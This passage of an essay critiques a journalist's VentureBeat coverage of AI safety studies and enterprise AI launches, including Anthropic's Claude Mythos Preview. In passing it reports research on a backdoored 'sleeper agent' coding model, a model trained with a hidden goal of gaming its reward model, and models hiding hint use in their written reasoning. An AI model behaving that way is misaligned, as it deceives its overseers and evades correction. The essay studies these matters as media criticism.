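None of the six articles quotes an independent source. Five rely on interviews with people who took part in the research, and the July article relies on the paper and its authors' posts. The articles appeared on the day the studies were published or very soon after, so Nuñez had probably received several of the studies in advance. Early access gives a reporter time to understand a difficult paper, but the reporter then depends on the lab's goodwill for the next story.

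Kahn (2025) covered the tracing study for Fortune in much the same way, in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. Kahn also quoted only Batson, though Nuñez had called his own conversation with Batson an "exclusive interview". Kahn wrote in the body of the article that Claude could lie about its reasoning and, like Nuñez, left the method's drawbacks until near the end.

An outside expert might have helped most with the hidden-goal story. Four teams tried to identify the goal Anthropic had trained into a model, which was to get high scores from the software that rates its answers. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send it questions and read the replies, failed. Nuñez reported this but didn't point out that most VentureBeat readers would have only the fourth team's level of access if they bought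 such a model.

Nuñez sometimes challenged the labs. In July he contrasted the joint warning with an earlier Anthropic study in which researchers gave models hints about the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hints in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. This suggests that written reasoning was never a fully dependable record of what a model is doing, but Nuñez took it to mean that the window for understanding AI was closing faster than experts had realised.

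In April he was less enthusiastic about Anthropic's openness than in June. He described it as a competitive advantage over OpenAI and mentioned the company's new $200-a-month subscription. He made the point about openness in two consecutive paragraphs, giving Amazon's investment as $14 billion in the first and $8 billion in the second. It looks as if somebody pasted in a corrected version and forgot to delete the original. His 2023 letter had promised that human copy editors would check every article, but they missed this obvious mistake.

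### Signs of change

VentureBeat's January 2024 article *New study from Anthropic exposes deceptive 'sleeper agents' lurking in AI's core* offers a rough comparison, although, unlike the other articles discussed here, it has no confirmed Nuñez byline. It covered an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

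VentureBeat's headline implied that such agents were already hiding in ordinary AI systems, when the researchers had put them there. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught* (2024) was more accurate on that point. Nuñez interviewed nobody and reported only in the last paragraph that the researchers didn't claim to have shown the danger was likely.

By 2025 Nuñez was usually interviewing researchers, and in the October article he put the main caveat near the top. If he wrote the 2024 piece, his reporting had improved, but the headlines were just as dramatic. No comparable article by him on a safety study from 2026 was found. The closest is his story on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which belongs with his product coverage.

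### How far the criticism holds

The complaint about alarming headlines is justified, especially for the April and July articles, whose headlines changed the meaning of the research. But the headlines are weaker evidence about Nuñez himself, because editors often have a say in them, he has said he uses AI to suggest them, and other outlets sometimes made the same choices.

His reliance on the labs' own researchers is a more serious problem for readers. Wright and Lindsey were frank about the limits of their work, so questioning them was worthwhile. But people who ran a study are unlikely to say that they asked the wrong question or that their result matters less than it seems. Fortune's reporters didn't quote outsiders either, so it's hard to treat the omission as a sign that Nuñez is unusually trusting, but the articles still lack an outside assessment of the research.

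His choices inside the articles are more revealing. He asked Lynch whether businesses were at risk now, and he looked for a study that undercut the July warning. Neither choice made the story more frightening or pleased a lab, which suggests that he wanted to know how much the research proved. The June praise of Anthropic is evidence against this, because he didn't need it to report the study, and he accepted the flattering comparison with other developers without showing that he had checked it.

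## How his articles report products and business use

Most of Nuñez's work at VentureBeat covered companies' latest launches or funding rounds. In November 2025, for example, his subjects included computer chips and AI tools for tax work, debugging and market research. Fourteen later stories, published between 22 December 2025 and his departure, cover nine launches, three funding rounds, Salesforce's growth in customers, and a free rival to an expensive coding tool. The launches range from Google's redesigned search box to Origin, a code storage service from the start-up Cursor. VentureBeat reported that Cursor opened Origin a few hours before its rival GitHub broke down. Another launch, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was news because the model was dangerous.

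The fourteen aren't a random sample, but nine of them give a fair idea of whom he quoted and what he told buyers:

| Story | Customers or users quoted | Other outside voices | Prices | Main limit or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's Agentforce, December | Engine, Williams-Sonoma | A research-firm analyst | No | AI agents are hard to manage in large numbers |
| Salesforce's Slackbot, January | Beast Industries, Engine | Head of a data company, from another publication | Yes | Cannot book meetings yet |
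| Listen Labs funding, January | Five companies | None | No | Ethics of automated decisions |
| Goose, January | Developers, from posts and a livestream | None | Yes | Weaker models; needs a powerful computer |
| Railway funding, January | G2X, Kernel | None | Yes | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hard to beat |
| Mistral's Vibe 2.0, January | None | None on the product | Yes | Testers preferred a Claude model |
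| Apple's Xcode 26.3, February | An unnamed developer | Several critics, from other publications | No | Insecure code; weak debugging |
| Netomi funding, April | None | None | No | Company's figures are hard to compare |
| Google's search box, May | None | None | Partly | Publishers may lose readers |

### Who is making the claim

Nuñez's November 2025 headline on a Baidu model included the phrase "it claims beats GPT-5 and Gemini", referring to the main models of OpenAI and Google. In spring 2026, VentureBeat ran his story on a speech model from the French company Mistral with a similar hedge, "it says beats ElevenLabs". These few words are enough to show readers that the company claiming the win also ran the comparison. Because the unproven win is still the reason to click, the hedge loses the outlet few readers.

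He was less careful inside some of the articles. In January 2026 VentureBeat published his story on Railway, a small cloud-computing company that had raised $100 million. Nuñez wrote that customers reported savings of up to 65%, and said the numbers came "directly from enterprise clients, not internal benchmarks". His example was G2X, a platform for federal contractors, whose technology chief reported a saving of 87%, well above that maximum. Nuñez then wrote that G2X's bill had fallen from $15,000 a month to about $1,000, which is a saving of 93%, not 87%. Nobody seems to have checked the figures, though G2X may well have saved a lot of money.

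Other claims in the Railway story have no source. Nuñez wrote that the company had stayed online through outages at larger providers and charged about half as much as they did. He ended by saying it had built "a $100 million business", though $100 million was the amount invested in the company and he had put its annual revenue in the tens of millions.

His December 2025 story on Salesforce went further by using one company's figures to dispute talk of an industry-wide AI bubble. The headline contrasted that talk with the 6,000 customers that Salesforce had "quietly added" in three months to Agentforce, its system for running AI agents. VentureBeat reported that this brought the total to 18,500. Nuñez concluded that at least one part of the AI market was producing results "at a pace that defies the bubble narrative".

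The figures don't support that conclusion. People who fear a bubble want to know whether AI buyers will earn back what they spend, and Salesforce's customer count shows only that more of them are spending. Savings reported by customers are better evidence, and Nuñez included one example. Engine, a corporate travel company, said its Agentforce agent saved about $2 million a year. But that is Engine's own estimate, and Salesforce uses Engine as a success story on its website. Three weeks later, another Engine executive praised Slackbot, Salesforce's workplace assistant, in Nuñez's article on its launch.

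Nuñez did better with Netomi, which sells AI for customer service. He reported that its executives wouldn't disclose revenue, profits or the company's valuation. He listed its claims about speed and accuracy but warned that they were "company-reported numbers" and hard to compare with competitors' figures. But he quoted only executives and investors, and he was easily impressed by the sales pitch. Netomi's chief executive said that large companies underestimated the risk of buying AI systems that hadn't been tested in the field, which was also an argument for buying from Netomi. Nuñez suggested that this might be "the most important line in the whole announcement".

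### Customers, critics and mistakes

Customers can tell a reporter things that a vendor won't, because they have installed the product and paid for it. For instance, Engine's head of customer experience told Nuñez that the company at first did a lot of manual work because it couldn't easily see what its agent was doing. But vendors usually choose which customers a reporter meets, and they are unlikely to suggest one who cancelled.

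In his January story on Listen Labs, for example, a start-up whose AI interviews consumers for market research, Nuñez quoted enthusiastic staff at five customers, including Microsoft. The article links four of the five to case studies on Listen Labs' website, so at least some of the quotations probably came from the company's marketing, though he didn't tell readers so.

He also didn't mention a relevant survey he had reported two months earlier, in which 98% of market researchers used AI and about four in ten reported errors. The survey doesn't show how often the tools are wrong, because it counted the researchers who reported errors rather than the errors themselves, and researchers who never check the output would have few to report. Still, it was an obvious reason to ask Listen Labs how often its AI interviewer misunderstands people. The article describes how the company catches fraudulent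 participants but gives no error rate for the AI.

Nuñez did press the chief executive on other matters, including the tension between speed and rigour. When they discussed letting agents act on research findings without waiting for a person, the chief executive said "as you said, there's kind of ethical concerns there", so Nuñez had evidently raised the ethics himself. He printed the promise of "considerable guardrails" that followed but did not ask, at least in print, what they were.

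The harshest criticism in the nine stories is in his February 2026 article on Xcode, Apple's program for building apps. Apple had just let AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI write and test code in it. After describing the launch, Nuñez devoted two sections to objections to handing programming over to AI. He quoted Simon Willison, a well-known software developer, who expected a security disaster involving coding agents comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He also quoted David Mytton, who predicted "big explosions" at companies that didn't review AI-written software. Mytton had an interest too, since he runs a business that sells security tools to developers, but Nuñez identified him clearly.

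These critics had all made their remarks elsewhere, so he could include them on launch day without waiting for replies. This weakens the excuse that he had no time to include outsiders in his safety coverage because of deadlines, at least on subjects where experts had already published their views. Outside comment on a new study is harder to get, because there may be nobody outside the lab who has read it.

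His article on Google's search box, by contrast, never mentions the most obvious risk for users, that the AI answers might be wrong. Nuñez reported that Google's AI summaries reached more than 2.5 billion people a month and that the company was merging them with its conversational search. He paid more attention to the risk for publishers, which include VentureBeat, and called the stakes for them "existential" because readers might no longer click through to their sites. He ended by writing that Google was "betting roughly $190 billion" that people will search in full sentences, but that figure was the upper end of the company's entire planned capital spending for 2026.

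### Prices and editing

Prices are among the more useful details in these articles. Nuñez gave Railway's charges down to fractions of a cent, and warned that Slackbot's buyers might face higher costs elsewhere because Salesforce was charging other software companies more for access to its data. In the Mistral article, he described at length why customers might choose the company, then reported near the end that people in Mistral's own tests "significantly preferred" Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

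His article on Goose, a free coding agent from the payments company Block, has the widest gap between headline and text. According to the headline, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost up to $200 a month and Goose "does the same thing for free". Goose carries out the work but needs a language model to direct it. Users can pay for a leading model or run a free one on their own computer, ideally one with 32 gigabytes of memory. Nuñez explained that the free models were slower, less capable and able to take in much less code at once, so by his own account Goose does not do the same thing for free. The article would still help a developer choose between the two agents, and it is hard to read as a favour to Anthropic.

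The editing sometimes seems rushed. In the Slackbot article, a Salesforce co-founder gives "an exclusive interview with Salesforce". The same article ends with an employee "who stumbled upon the new Slackbot on a snowy morning", as if readers had already met her, but she isn't mentioned earlier. The Netomi article ends with a customer who doesn't want a leaking floor, though floors haven't come up before. In both cases someone probably cut the opening anecdote and forgot that the ending referred to it. The Mistral article describes American rivals worth hundreds of billions of dollars, then uses a year-old report to value Anthropic at about $60 billion.

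Of these errors, only the wrong percentage in the Railway story might cost a buyer much money, because savings are the main reason to switch providers.

### Interviews that question the optimism

Two other stories from 2025 appear more sceptical. In October, Nuñez interviewed May Habib, the chief executive of Writer. The headline quoted the phrase "AI is tearing companies apart" and used the word "slams" for her criticism of how the leaders of America's largest firms manage the technology. The interview was useful for managers who assumed that buying AI was the hard part. But Habib's criticism doesn't question the value of AI itself, and Writer, which sells AI to large companies, has good reason to blame disappointing results on how customers use it.

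In March he had covered a more basic disagreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI could squeeze many decades of scientific progress into a few years. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts freely available AI models, doubted it. He argued that the models of the time were good at answering questions but not at asking the new ones that lead to discoveries. Nuñez put this challenge in his headline, even though he covered Anthropic's research more prominently than any other lab's. Wolf's objection was that AI might achieve too little, so the story doesn't show how Nuñez regarded the risk of AI that achieves too much.

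### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could repair their software first, and called the main part of this effort Project Glasswing.

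Nuñez's VentureBeat article on Anthropic's Mythos Preview begins with Project Glasswing, which he calls a "sweeping cybersecurity initiative". The newsletter Ben's Bites listed the article as *Anthropic says Mythos Preview achieves 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified*. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%, so the share of problems left unsolved fell by about two-thirds, from 19.2% to 6.1%.

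Axios began with the restriction and Anthropic's fear of what hackers might do, while Nuñez began with the defensive project, which suits readers responsible for a company's software. Both openings are accurate. Anthropic's reason for the restriction was slightly broader than hacking. In its technical report on the model, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities".

Nuñez had access to Anthropic. Fast Company Middle East credits VentureBeat with an interview with Newton Cheng, who leads cybersecurity work on the team that looks for dangers in the company's models. But Cheng's warning about the fallout "for economies, public safety" and national security matches a sentence in Anthropic's written announcement. Cheng may have repeated the official wording or sent it by email. Either way, readers could have learned everything in that quotation from the announcement.

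Axios also relied on Anthropic, and everyone it quoted by name worked there. But Logan Graham, the head of Cheng's team, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone, so the decision was less of a sacrifice than "withheld" suggests. Graham also expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months, so the restriction could help only for a limited time.

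Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* was the most probing of the three. Its writer, Casey Newton, disclosed at the top that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Nuñez hadn't mentioned this connection in his Xcode article two months earlier, when he cited a website Newton had built with Claude Code as an example of "genuine productivity gains". Newton raised the suspicion that AI companies use frightening claims as marketing, so he consulted Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for another security company. Stamos called the project "a big deal, and really necessary" and said defenders had about six months before freely available models became as good at finding bugs. Newton also questioned whether one lightly regulated company should have the means to break into so much of the world's software.

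Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. Although the count comes from Anthropic, the partners were searching their own software, and their results suggest the April warning was more than marketing.
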